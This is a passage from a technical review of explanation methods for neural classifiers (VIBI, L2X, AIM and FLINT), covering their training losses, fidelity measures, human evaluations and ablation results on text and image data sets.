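The paper's main table omits that last setting. VIBI wins all six digit settings in that table, but the supplement contains five more, and at $\beta = 0.1$ L2X wins three of them: 64 single pixels, 96 single pixels and 20 patches of 4×4. It wins the two single-pixel settings by less than a point. Over all 15 settings for reviews and digits, VIBI is ahead in 11. The penalty may well help on average, but by how much is uncertain. L2X's win on three five-word phrases looks more stable than most of these results, because VIBI's score in that setting stays between 66.0% and 66.2% at every positive $\beta$.

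### What people made of the explanations

For the film reviews, Bang and colleagues hired online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw five words that one of the methods had selected from a review and judged whether the review was positive, negative or neutral. The test used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, 200 for VIBI and 100 for each of the other methods, with five workers per review. Workers' answers matched the classifier's label 44.7% of the time with VIBI, compared with 35.6% for L2X, 34.2% for saliency maps and 33.8% for LIME. Random guessing would match 33.3% of the time.

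These figures count both "neutral" and the opposite verdict as failures. Separating the two gives a different result. The table adds up the supplement's figures for positive and negative reviews, and its last column leaves out the neutral answers.

| Method | Same verdict | Opposite verdict | Neutral | Same verdict, without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBI | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.3% | 57% |
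| L2X | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.6% | 65% |
| Saliency maps | 34.2% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 59% |
| LIME | 33.8% | 17.4% | 48.8% | 66% |

VIBI has the most right answers because far fewer workers answered "neutral". It also has the most wrong answers, and when workers chose a side, they were right less often with VIBI than with any other method. Bang and colleagues point out that LIME has few wrong answers because it tends to select words such as "that" and "the", which most people read as neutral. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but it does not excuse VIBI's errors. Readers can tell that an explanation made up only of filler words is no help, but the wrong opinion words give them a false belief about the classifier.

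For the digits, 16 graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, who had all taken a machine learning course, rated explanations made of four patches. On their scale, 0 meant random highlighting, 3 an insufficient or redundant explanation and 5 a concise one. VIBI averaged 3.53, only 0.08 points above saliency maps at 3.45, while L2X averaged 1.94 and LIME 1.37. VIBI scored higher on six of the ten digits. Saliency maps scored higher on the other four, and led by about half a point on the digit 1.

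The students judged whether the patches captured the key characteristics of a digit. This is a reasonable test of clarity, but patches can score well by matching a person's idea of a 7, even if the classifier didn't rely on them. Similarly, in the word test, a person can guess the verdict from words that the classifier ignored. Neither test included SHAP, which had matched VIBI on approximator fidelity for the same four patches.

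### Screening predictions about immune receptors

The receptor experiment was meant to show a practical use for VIBI. Its classifier learned from VDJdb, a database of receptors and the protein fragments (epitopes) they recognise. The classifier found 79% of the binding pairs in VDJdb (a recall of 0.79), but only 40% of those in IEDB, another database.

Bang and colleagues looked for a way to tell which predictions on the new data to trust. They checked whether the individual amino acids VIBI selected to explain the prediction for an IEDB receptor matched those it selected for a VDJdb receptor with the same epitope. In their example, VIBI highlighted the amino acids S and Y at the same positions in both receptors. The classifier gave receptors with such a match higher binding scores than receptors without one, and the difference was significant for five of the six epitopes that the databases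 share (p = 0.41 for the sixth). Bang and colleagues conclude that a user can safely follow a positive prediction that comes with a match.

The data cannot support this conclusion, because the IEDB set contains only pairs that bind. Every positive prediction on it is correct, with or without a match, so the experiment could not show whether matching filters out false positives. Receptors might also get similar explanations and scores simply because their sequences are alike. Ruling this out would have required a comparison with plain sequence similarity.

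### AIM's design

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) retested VIBI and L2X on text in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, an ICLR 2023 paper that introduces a competing method, AIM. The retest is independent of VIBI's developers but not neutral, because they were testing rivals to their own method.

AIM combines a selector and an approximator with a third network, which produces a table of weights $W_x$ for each input. The table has a row for each word and a column for each class. Training repeatedly masks some of the words at random, following the selector's probabilities, and runs the target classifier on what remains. The weights must then predict the classifier's answer:

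$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{CE}\bigl(\tilde y,\; \mathrm{softmax}(W_x^{\top} z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $z$ is the mask, $\tilde y$ is the class that the classifier predicts for the masked input, and CE is the cross-entropy. Softmax turns the summed weights into probabilities. Suppose a mask keeps only "great" and "plot". Their weights are 2.0 and 0.1 for "positive", and 0.2 and 0.1 for "negative". The sums are 2.1 and 0.3, so the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14. If the classifier also labels this masked input positive, the loss is small.

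This is LIME's linear model, except that one network produces the weights for every input. A second loss, similar to L2X's, trains the approximator to recover the classifier's prediction on the whole text from the masked version, which steers the selector towards informative words. A third term pushes the weights of unneeded words towards zero. To explain a prediction, AIM returns the words with the highest weights in the predicted class's column. The selector gives each word its own probability of being kept, so the user doesn't have to fix $k$ before training.

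AIM needs both of its main losses. On film reviews, the classifier's prediction stayed the same for 99.6% of texts when it received only the ten words AIM selected. This fell to 80.7% without the weight table and to 61.7% with weights trained on uniformly random masks.

### Measures and results of the retest

Vo and colleagues call this kind of agreement faithfulness or post-hoc accuracy. Post-hoc accuracy is the safer name, because agreement alone does not make an explanation faithful. The measure uses the target classifier's output on the masked text, whereas VIBI's two fidelity scores use the approximator. Chen and colleagues had applied the same test to L2X.

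Two other measures concern the selected words themselves, and lower is better for both. Purity is the percentage of selected words that are punctuation or stopwords, such as "the". Brevity is the number of distinct words selected, counting synonyms as one.

The experiments used three classifiers: a recurrent network for IMDB reviews (85.4% accurate), a network for hate speech in the HateXplain data set (69.6%) and a convolutional network that sorts AG News articles into four topics (89.7%). The comparison also included FI, a gradient-based method that estimates each feature's importance from random variations of the input. Each explanation had ten words. Vo and colleagues tuned every method for the highest post-hoc accuracy and averaged the results over five training runs, which is sounder than reporting the best of three.

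| Data set and measure | AIM | L2X | LIME | VIBI | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: post-hoc accuracy (%) | 99.6 | 84.8 | 79.0 | 56.8 | 71.7 |
| IMDB: purity (%) | 8.2 | 12.9 | 36.6 | 30.9 | 30.3 |
| IMDB: brevity | 2.48 | 2.51 | 7.73 | 3.86 | 3.66 |
| HateXplain: post-hoc accuracy (%) | 93.0 | 75.3 | 80.6 | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| HateXplain: purity (%) | 19.8 | 21.9 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 33.1 |
| HateXplain: brevity | 3.88 | 4.36 | 7.59 | 4.56 | 4.23 |
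| AG News: post-hoc accuracy (%) | 97.9 | 90.1 | 86.6 | 66.6 | 76.1 |
| AG News: purity (%) | 3.8 | 6.6 | 29.2 | 21.2 | 27.6 |
| AG News: brevity | 3.39 | 3.94 | 8.76 | 4.07 | 4.91 |

AIM has the best result in every row, and VIBI has the lowest post-hoc accuracy on two of the three data sets. The brevity scores are not a fair test of VIBI, because an explanation that repeats "great" ten times would get the best possible score, and VIBI's stated aim is to avoid such repetition. LIME scores badly on brevity mainly because it never selects the same word twice.

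AIM's post-hoc accuracy should also be discounted somewhat. AIM is trained on the target classifier's outputs for masked texts, which are what post-hoc accuracy measures, whereas L2X and VIBI are trained only on its outputs for whole texts. AIM can also select words for a class that the classifier did not predict, which Vo and colleagues present as a strength because it could help users explore alternative outcomes. On IMDB, the classifier predicted "negative" for 98.1% of reviews when given ten words selected for that class, and "positive" for 99.0% when given ten words selected for "positive". Nearly every review therefore contains ten words that produce a negative prediction and ten that produce a positive one, so a method can score almost 100% without finding the words that determined the original prediction.

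Removing the selected words and keeping the rest gives better evidence, partly because a review with ten words missing still looks much like a normal review. On IMDB, the log-odds of the classifier's verdict, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell by an average of 7.53 when AIM's words were removed, 2.92 when L2X's were removed and 0.09 when VIBI's were removed. These drops would lower a probability of 90% to 0.5%, 33% and 89%, respectively. Removing VIBI's words made almost no difference on IMDB or AG News, but on HateXplain it lowered the log-odds by 1.41, the same as removing FI's words.

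VIBI's retest result is hard to reconcile with its original tests, where it was about level with L2X on reviews. Vo and colleagues tried 18 combinations of temperature and $\beta$ on IMDB, and VIBI's post-hoc accuracy stayed between 55.2% and 56.8%. If the penalty were responsible for the low accuracy, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 2 should have reduced it further, but it had no visible effect. The cause may be some other difference between the VIBI and L2X implementations. Vo and colleagues report no value of $\beta$ below 0.1. Running the VIBI program with $\beta = 0$ would have been a useful check, because its accuracy should then match L2X's 84.8%.

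They also found that L2X's choices were inconsistent across values of $k$. In one review, L2X selected "amazing" when trained to pick five words, left it out when trained to pick ten, and ranked it ninth when trained to pick twenty. Post-hoc accuracy on IMDB hardly changed, at 83.4%, 84.8% and 84.1%. VIBI's digit patches had been more consistent.

In a final test, 30 university students judged the sentiment of 50 film reviews after seeing only ten selected words from each. Excluding neutral answers, they identified the true sentiment 90.1% of the time when AIM selected the words, 84.1% with LIME and 83.0% with L2X. Neutral answers made up 8.4% of the total for AIM, 19.2% for LIME and 12.2% for L2X. The students did not see VIBI's selections, so this test cannot show whether VIBI's words would mislead readers as often as they did in the Mechanical Turk experiment.

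## How FLINT learns attributes from hidden layers

L2X, VIBI and AIM explain a prediction by pointing to parts of the input. FLINT names a few learned attributes instead, and it computes them from numbers that the target classifier has already produced on the way to its own prediction. For an input $x$, the steps are:

1. The classifier $f$ processes $x$ as usual. FLINT collects the outputs of a few chosen hidden layers in one long vector, $f_I(x)$, where $I$ is the list of chosen layers.
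2. A shallow network $\Psi$, with about three layers, turns that vector into $J$ numbers, none of them negative: $\Phi(x) = \Psi(f_I(x))$. Each number $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of one attribute.
3. A linear layer multiplies the attributes by a table of weights $W$, which has a row for each attribute and a column for each class. Softmax turns the resulting class scores into probabilities, so the interpreter's output is $g(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^\top \Phi(x))$.
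4. A decoder $d$ tries to rebuild $x$ from $\Phi(x)$ alone. It matters mainly during training.

A hypothetical interpreter has four attributes and two classes, "car" and "truck". For one picture, $\Phi(x) = (2, 0.5, 0, 1)$. The weights are $(1.5, -1, 3, 0.5)$ for "car" and $(1.5, 0, 3, -1)$ for "truck". The class scores are then 3 and 2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

The weights in $W$ are the same for every input. In AIM and SENN, a network produces new weights for each input, and that network is no easier to interpret than the classifier. Parekh and colleagues chose fixed weights for this reason, and mention that a decision tree could replace the linear layer. The formula also has no constant term. If no attribute is active, every class score is zero and all classes are equally likely, so any difference between the class probabilities comes entirely from the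 attributes. This simplicity moves all the difficulty into $\Psi$, because a weighted sum of 24 attributes explains something only if a person can tell what the attributes mean.

### Which layers, and how many attributes

Parekh and colleagues ran their main experiments on four small-image datasets: MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothes), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) and ten classes from QuickDraw (sketches). For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the classifier was a small convolutional network modelled on LeNet, and FLINT took its input from the last convolutional layer. For CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw, the classifier was a ResNet18, and FLINT took its input from the sixth and seventh of the network's eight convolutional blocks.

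FLINT leaves out the eighth block because including it made the attributes trivial. Only one attribute responded to each picture, and each attribute responded to only one class. Such attributes just repeat the classifier's output, so "the dog attribute is active" doesn't explain why the network classified a picture as a dog. The last block is so close to the class scores that $\Psi$ can do well by passing them on. Using earlier layers makes this shortcut harder but somewhat reduces fidelity.

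The number of attributes $J$ was 25 for digits and clothes, 24 for sketches and 36 for CIFAR-10. Two harder data sets needed more, with 72 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 180 for CUB-200, which has photographs of 200 bird species. The interpreter could give every class its own attribute on the four smaller data sets, which have ten classes each, but not on CIFAR-100 or CUB-200, where there are fewer attributes than classes.

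### What each loss is for

FLINT's interpretation loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \beta L_{\text{of}} + \gamma L_{\text{if}} + \delta L_{\text{cd}}$$

The weight $\beta$ has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in VIBI.

**Output fidelity**, $L_{\text{of}}$, is a cross-entropy that penalises differences between the interpreter's output and the classifier's. Without it, the attributes might describe the image well but be unrelated to the prediction.

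**Input fidelity**, $L_{\text{if}}$, is the squared difference between the picture and the decoder's reconstruction:

$$L_{\text{if}} = \sum_{x} \bigl(d(\Phi(x)) - x\bigr)^2$$

For MNIST, the decoder has to produce 784 pixel values from 25 numbers. If an attribute only meant "this is a 7", the decoder could draw little more than an average 7 from it, so the loss favours attributes that record how one 7 differs from another, such as the slant of a stroke. SENN had already used a similar penalty. However, attributes can give a good reconstruction without making sense to people. Each could mix several visual properties, as long as together they contained the same information.

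**Conciseness and diversity** share one loss:

$$L_{\text{cd}} = -\mathcal{E}(\bar\Phi) + \sum_{x} \mathcal{E}(\Phi(x)) + \eta \sum_{x} \|\Phi(x)\|_1$$

Here $\bar\Phi$ is the average attribute vector over a batch of training images, and $\|\Phi(x)\|_1$ is the sum of one image's attributes. $\mathcal{E}$ is an entropy that Parekh and colleagues took from work on image search. Since attributes don't add up to 1, $\mathcal{E}$ applies softmax to them before computing the entropy.

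The middle term keeps explanations short by encouraging one attribute to stand out for each picture. For $\Phi(x) = (2, 0.5, 0, 1)$, softmax gives $(0.58, 0.13, 0.08, 0.21)$, with an entropy of 1.60 bits out of a possible 2. Tripling every attribute lowers the entropy to 0.38 bits, even though the same attributes are active. Adding 1 to every attribute leaves the entropy at 1.60 bits, even though all four attributes are now active. So entropy alone neither keeps the attributes small nor sets the unneeded ones to zero. The last term, the $\ell_1$ term, penalises both changes, rising from 3.5 to 10.5 when the attributes are tripled and to 7.5 when 1 is added to each. Parekh and colleagues added it because training often went badly when nothing limited the size of the attributes.

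The $-\mathcal{E}(\bar\Phi)$ term rewards the use of different attributes for different pictures. Suppose there are two attributes and every picture in a batch has values $(6, 0)$. Each picture has an entropy of only 0.03 bits, but so does the average, and the second attribute is never used. If half the pictures have $(6, 0)$ and the other half $(0, 6)$, each picture's entropy is still 0.03 bits, but the average is $(3, 3)$, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

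Parekh and colleagues say that diversity is also important for preventing attributes from each belonging to a single class. The diversity term can't prevent this by itself, because with ten equally common classes and ten attributes, giving each class its own attribute would make every picture's entropy low and the batch entropy as high as possible, which is ideal for both entropy terms. The reconstruction loss is a better safeguard, because it is hard to rebuild a picture from only its class label. The tuning notes support this reading, since the attributes became exclusive to single classes and the reconstruction error was high when $\beta$ was too high.

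### How the weights were set

| Setting | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes $J$ | 25 | 25 | 36 | 24 |
| Training epochs | 12 | 12 | 25 | 12 |
| Output fidelity $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Input fidelity $\gamma$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness and diversity $\delta$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Strength of the $\ell_1$ term $\eta$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

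Parekh and colleagues raised $\gamma$ until the reconstruction error fell by at least half during training. They chose $\beta$ high enough for the interpreter to agree with the classifier on at least about 90% of inputs, but low enough to avoid attributes that belong to single classes. For QuickDraw, this meant reducing $\beta$ to 0.1. A fidelity of just over 90% is therefore partly a result of how they chose $\beta$.

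The FLINT paper sets $\delta$ and $\eta$ mostly by rule of thumb and reports that small changes make little difference. Since the $\ell_1$ term sits inside $L_{\text{cd}}$, its effective weight is $\delta\eta$, or 0.1 for the digits and 0.3 for the sketches.

Applying FLINT to a new classifier therefore takes judgement in choosing the layers, the number of attributes and four weights. The user also has to inspect the attributes to check that they have not become trivial, because a trivial set can score very well on both fidelity and conciseness.

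### The order of the probabilities in the output loss

The FLINT papers print the output loss as

$$L_{\text{of}} = -\sum_x g(x)^\top \log f(x)$$

and the L2I paper has the reverse order, $-f(x)^\top \log g(x)$. Let the classifier's output be $f = (0.7, 0.3)$, and let $g = (q, 1-q)$. FLINT's version becomes

$$-q \log_2 0.7 - (1-q)\log_2 0.3 = 1.74 - 1.22\,q$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at the endpoint $q = 1$. L2I's version is $-0.7\log_2 q - 0.3\log_2(1-q)$. Its slope is zero where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.7$.

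| Interpreter's output $g$ | $-g^\top \log f$ (FLINT) | $-f^\top \log g$ (L2I) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.13 bits | 1.00 bits |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.64 bits | 1.10 bits |
| (1, 0) | 0.51 bits | infinite |

The same holds for any number of classes. With $f$ fixed, FLINT's version is an average of the values $-\log f_i$, weighted by $g$, so it is lowest when all the weight falls on the classifier's top class, where $-\log f_i$ is smallest. L2I's version equals the entropy of $f$ plus the divergence $D(f\,\|\,g)$, which reaches its minimum of zero only when $g = f$.

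An interpreter trained with FLINT's printed loss would also take much longer to recover from a confident error than one trained with L2I's version. For example, when the interpreter wrongly outputs $g = (0.01, 0.99)$, the slope of the loss with respect to its first class score is only 0.008 in FLINT's version, but about 0.69 in L2I's (using natural logarithms).

Joint training also updates the classifier. For a given $g$, the printed loss is lowest at $f = g$, so it pulls the classifier towards the interpreter while pushing the interpreter towards certainty. Together, these effects lead both networks to put probability 1 on the same class. This outcome also minimises the prediction loss if the class is correct.

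The early preprint and the published NeurIPS version give the loss in the same order, though an error in the preprint could have carried over.

### Switching the losses on

Parekh and colleagues found that using all the losses from the start often led to very poor training. They introduce them in stages instead:

| Epoch | Active losses |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Prediction, input fidelity |
| 3 | Prediction, input fidelity, output fidelity |
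| 4 onwards | All, including conciseness and diversity |

Adding these losses later makes sense because the classifier's outputs are close to random at first, so there is nothing useful to imitate. After two epochs (passes through the training data), the classifier is reasonably accurate and the attributes already carry information about the picture. A penalty on active attributes from the start might switch some of them off before they had learned anything. The exact epoch at which the losses are added matters little, as long as they have enough time to take effect.

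### From attributes to an explanation

To explain one prediction, FLINT computes how much each attribute adds to the score of the predicted class $\hat y$, and divides by the largest of these contributions in absolute value:

$$\alpha_j = \phi_j(x)\, w_{j,\hat y} \qquad\qquad r_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\max_i |\alpha_i|}$$

The result $r_j$ is the attribute's relevance score. In the car example it works out like this:

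| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation $\phi_j$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight for "car" | 1.5 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Contribution $\alpha_j$ | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relevance $r_j$ | 1 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

The explanation contains every attribute whose relevance exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, it contains only attribute 1, and at 0.1 it would contain attributes 1 and 4. Attribute 3 has the largest weight but no relevance, because it is not active in this picture. Parekh and colleagues define an explanation by the signed score, so it leaves out attribute 2, which counts against "car". Their conciseness measure uses the absolute value, so it would include all three attributes at 0.1.

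Dividing by the largest contribution makes the scores easy to compare within a picture. Doubling every weight in $W$ would not change the scores, so an overconfident interpreter can give the same explanation as a well-calibrated one. But the strongest attribute always gets a score of 1 or −1, even on a picture where all the contributions are tiny, so a user can't tell from the scores how strong the evidence was.

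A more serious problem is that relevance measures an attribute's contribution only to the predicted class. In the example, attribute 1 has a weight of 1.5 for both "car" and "truck". Setting the attribute to zero lowers both class scores by 3 and leaves the probability of "car" at 0.73. Setting attribute 4 to zero changes the scores to 2.5 for "car" and 3 for "truck", so the prediction becomes "truck". Yet at a threshold of 0.2, the explanation includes attribute 1 and omits attribute 4.

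Classes in FLINT often share attributes. The wheel attribute shared by cars and trucks can help explain why the network recognized a vehicle, but probably not why it predicted "car" rather than "truck". Comparing the attribute contributions to the two leading classes would explain that choice, and the interpreter already has all the numbers needed.

FLINT gives these explanations only when $g$ and $f$ predict the same class. If they disagree, Parekh and colleagues suggest examining the input more closely, since the disagreement may be a reason to distrust $f$'s prediction. The attributes may still be useful if $g$ ranks $f$'s predicted class near the top.

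### Averaging for a global explanation

For a global explanation, FLINT averages the relevance scores over the training pictures that receive a given class, using either all of them or a random sample:

$$r_{j,c} = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{x \in S_c} r_{j,x}$$

$S_c$ is the set of pictures with predicted class $c$. The global explanation lists every pair of class and attribute for which the attribute's average relevance over $S_c$ exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it lists 24 of the 240 possible pairs on QuickDraw and 32 of 360 on CIFAR-10, few enough for a person to look through.

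The average takes into account how often and how strongly an attribute responds. Reading the weights in $W$ directly would be quicker, but it would overrate attributes that have a large weight and are seldom active, like attribute 3 in the example. Positive and negative scores also cannot cancel out in the average, because an attribute's weight for a given class is fixed and its activations are never negative, so its contribution to that class always has the same sign.

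The average combines strength and frequency. An attribute with a relevance of 1 in 15% of a class's pictures and 0 in the rest has an average of 0.15, so it is excluded at a threshold of 0.2, while an attribute with a relevance of 0.25 in every picture is kept. This could hide attributes that matter a great deal for a rare variety of a class. One FashionMNIST attribute responds to heels, which only some sandals have. It passed the threshold, but an attribute for a rarer feature might not.

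### Showing an attribute to a person

Attributes are numbered but not named, so to find out what one represents, Parekh and colleagues first collect the three training pictures of a class that activate it most. These pictures often give a good idea of what the attribute detects. For example, of two attributes for the digit 1, one seems to respond to vertical strokes and the other to diagonal strokes. In other cases, the pictures have too much in common to show which feature matters. When the top three for a CIFAR-10 attribute all show white dogs, the attribute might respond to the fur, the face or the outline.

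The next step is activation maximisation, which changes a picture so that the attribute responds more strongly. It searches for the picture $x$ that maximises

$$\lambda_\phi\, \phi_j(x) - \lambda_{tv}\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \lambda_{bo}\,\mathrm{Bo}(x)$$

TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it suppresses speckled noise. Bo penalises pixel values outside the normal range. The search takes 300 steps, each adjusting all the pixels in the direction that improves the total.

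Such searches usually start from random noise. This often failed with very deep classifiers, because the attribute never became active or the result was too noisy to read. Parekh and colleagues therefore start from one of the top pictures, dimmed to 30% of its original intensity (40% for CIFAR-10). The pattern is faintly present from the beginning, and the search strengthens it. For the white dogs, the search mainly enhanced the area around the eyes and nose. For the sandals, it brought out a thin diagonal stroke with empty space around it.

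Starting from a real picture makes the results easier to read, but some of what appears may come from that picture and not from the attribute. A pattern that recurs in different classes is more likely to come from the attribute. One FashionMNIST attribute brings out long sleeves in pullovers, coats and shirts, though all three have sleeves anyway. A QuickDraw attribute produces very similar strokes in dogs and lions; the strokes correspond to a dog's ears and mouth and to a lion's mane. Starting from pictures that lack the pattern would be a stricter test.

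Another way to inspect an attribute is to have the decoder reconstruct an image twice, once from all the attributes and once with that attribute set to zero. The difference between the two reconstructions indicates what the attribute contributed. For cat sketches, this suggested that one attribute mainly represents the left ear and another the right. Parekh and colleagues caution that the comparison does not always help, because several attributes may share the same information.

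FLINT's methods for visualising attributes work less well on large photographs. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), who include all three of FLINT's developers, report in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* that the pictures that activate an attribute most do not show which feature it responds to, and that activation maximisation fills the image with repeated patterns that are hard to make out. Their example is an attribute for yellow heads in birds, which a viewer could easily fail to recognise from FLINT's picture. An attribute's written label is therefore always a person's interpretation of a few images, and even exact relevance scores are only as informative as that interpretation.

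### Joint training and the post-hoc form

In joint training, the output loss helps train all the classifier's layers, while the reconstruction and conciseness losses help train those up to the last one that FLINT reads. The hidden layers can therefore learn to keep details that the decoder needs, even if a classifier trained only for accuracy would have discarded them.

FLINT's results show little sign of the accuracy loss that Bang and colleagues feared from joint training. On all four data sets, the jointly trained classifier's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of that of the same network trained alone, and on two it was slightly higher. Networks with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes for different reasons, so the explanation applies only to the jointly trained classifier.

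In the post-hoc form, Parekh and colleagues freeze the classifier, drop the prediction loss and train only $\Psi$, $W$ and the decoder. None of the remaining losses uses the correct labels, so unlabelled pictures would be enough for training. But the interpreter can use only the information in the hidden layers. If the classifier has discarded the background of a photograph by the sixth block, no choice of $\Psi$ can recover it, and the decoder cannot learn to draw it.

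Post-hoc training used almost all the same settings as joint training, but $\beta$ was lowered from 0.6 to 0.3 on CIFAR-10 because the attributes were again becoming exclusive to single classes. This happened possibly because a classifier trained only for accuracy separates the classes more sharply in its late layers, which makes it easier for the interpreter to learn class-exclusive attributes. The post-hoc interpreter still agrees with the classifier on most test images, though less often on CIFAR-10 than the jointly trained one does.

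Parekh and colleagues point out that the interpreter $g$ could make the final decisions itself, leaving $f$ only to supply the hidden layers. The attributes would then determine the prediction by construction, and the question of whether $g$ matches $f$ would no longer arise, but the meaning of the attributes would be just as hard to establish. Accuracy would fall by 0.3 to 3.7 points on the four data sets, with the largest loss on FashionMNIST. The by-design audio system in *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* uses the interpreter's output as its prediction in this way.

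### Size and cost

The interpreter is small compared with the classifier, mainly because it reuses the classifier's layers. These are the approximate numbers of parameters that Parekh and colleagues give:

| Part | LeNet version | ResNet18 version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier $f$ | 800,000 | 11 million |
| Interpreter ($\Psi$ and $W$) | 70,000 | 530,000 |
| Decoder $d$ | 3,000 | 4.9 million |

Nearly all the parameters of the larger decoder are in its last layer, which produces the pixel values. Computing relevance scores doesn't require the decoder, so a trained ResNet18 system can omit it, leaving only about 5% more parameters than the classifier alone.

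Joint training with ResNet18 takes about 10% longer than training the classifier alone. For the small digit classifier it takes twice as long, because the added networks have about as many layers as the classifier. On one Nvidia P100 GPU, FLINT trained in just under nine minutes on MNIST and in about 26 minutes on CIFAR-10. SENN took 4.5 to 8.7 times as long as FLINT across the four data sets, mostly because its loss includes a gradient of the output with respect to the input, which slows every training step. The two methods also used different underlying networks on the photographs and sketches, which may explain part of the gap there.

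If the user already knows what the attributes mean, FLINT can explain a new picture in a single forward pass. Showing the user what they mean requires a global explanation, which for QuickDraw takes 21,600 optimisation steps (24 class-attribute pairs, three pictures per pair and 300 steps per picture) but only has to be produced once. FLINT can also show how an attribute appears in the particular picture being explained. This requires a new 300-step search for each attribute, much as LIME has to start afresh with every input.

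## What the learned attributes contribute

Parekh and colleagues tested FLINT's design by changing one part at a time and retraining. Most of these tests used a ResNet18 classifier and the QuickDraw sketches. Some choices that raise fidelity also make the attributes less informative about the picture.

### The number of attributes

| Data set | Attributes $J$ | Reconstruction error | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
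| MNIST | 4 | 0.058 | 87.4% |
| MNIST | 8 | 0.053 | 97.5% |
| MNIST | 25 | 0.029 | 98.8% |
| QuickDraw | 4 | 0.094 | 19.5% |
| QuickDraw | 8 | 0.079 | 57.6% |
| QuickDraw | 24 | 0.069 | 90.8% |

With four attributes, the QuickDraw interpreter agrees with its classifier little more often than if it guessed among the ten classes, while the MNIST interpreter does so on seven out of every eight digits. The linear layer can help explain why. If only one attribute is active in a picture, every class score is that attribute's activation times a fixed weight, so the same class always scores highest. Four attributes can then cover at most four classes. If the classes are equally common, fidelity cannot exceed 40% with four attributes or 80% with eight. The QuickDraw results are below these limits.

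The MNIST result is far above 40%, so the interpreter must be using attributes in combination. Two attributes are enough to separate three classes if the weights are $(3, 0)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 3)$. The first class wins when only the first attribute is active, the third when only the second is active, and the middle one when both are equally active. Ten classes therefore don't require ten attributes, but training has to allow combinations. Compared with the MNIST settings, the QuickDraw settings put less weight on output fidelity and more on the $\ell_1$ penalty against active attributes. Parekh and colleagues kept these settings when they reduced $J$, so some of the collapse on QuickDraw may come from the settings rather than the shortage of attributes.

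Small sets are also harder to understand. With four attributes on MNIST, each was relevant to many digits, and the pictures made by activation maximisation mixed several patterns. Since a large set gives a person more attributes to inspect, Parekh and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest $J$ beyond which fidelity rises only slowly, estimated by cross-validation on the training data.

If the number of attributes, $J$, is chosen by fidelity alone, MNIST might need little more than eight, because going from 8 to 25 adds only 1.3 points of fidelity. But the same increase cuts the reconstruction error by almost half. The extra attributes hold a good deal of information about how each digit looks, which the interpreter hardly needs for predicting the class but which a smaller $J$ would lose.

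### Fidelity against content

The choice of hidden layer also has a large effect. Parekh and colleagues trained FLINT on QuickDraw three times, each time using a single hidden layer at a different depth. The last column gives the average number of attributes per explanation at a relevance threshold of 0.2.

| Layer read | Classifier accuracy | Fidelity | Reconstruction error | Attributes per explanation |
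|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th convolutional | 85.2% | 78.0% | 0.074 | 1.87 |
| 13th convolutional | 85.6% | 85.6% | 0.073 | 1.91 |
| 16th convolutional | 86.5% | 96.0% | 0.081 | 1.56 |

After the 9th layer, the classifier still has about eight convolutional layers to apply before it predicts the class. The interpreter has only its own shallow network to make a prediction from that layer's output, and the prediction often differs from the classifier's. When the interpreter uses the output of the 16th layer, little further processing is needed to predict the class.

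The 16th layer looks best on accuracy, fidelity and conciseness. But by the usual way of counting, it belongs to ResNet18's last block, which FLINT normally avoids because attributes learned there tend to repeat the class label. The only warning of this in the table is the reconstruction error, which rises by only 11% between the 13th layer and the 16th.

Reading the 9th layer gives the attributes more scope to describe the picture, but it also leaves more of the classifier's decision outside the layers that the two networks share, so using an earlier layer doesn't necessarily make the interpretation more faithful to the classifier. The sixth and seventh blocks, which the main experiments use, are a compromise.

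Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) ran into the same trade-off in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, which attached a similar interpreter to a ResNet18. One layer turns the network's final features into concepts, a second predicts the class from those concepts, and a decoder reconstructs the image. On CIFAR-10, with ten concepts for ten classes, fidelity was 99.1%, but each concept represented features of a single class.

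Sarkar and colleagues say this happens because CIFAR-10's classes have few features in common. That is at most part of the explanation, because FLINT found a wheel attribute shared by cars and trucks in the same pictures. The design also makes one concept per class an easy solution, since it takes the final features as input and has exactly as many concepts as classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the same design had only 100 concepts, too few to give each class its own. One concept covered tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat, and fidelity was lower, at 90.2%.

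### What the decoder adds

When Parekh and colleagues trained FLINT without the reconstruction loss, explanations remained short and classes still shared attributes. But for most attributes, the images that activated them most strongly had no visible pattern in common. With the loss, this was true of only a few attributes, probably because the decoder has to turn each attribute back into pixels, which is easier if the attribute stands for the same visual pattern every time.

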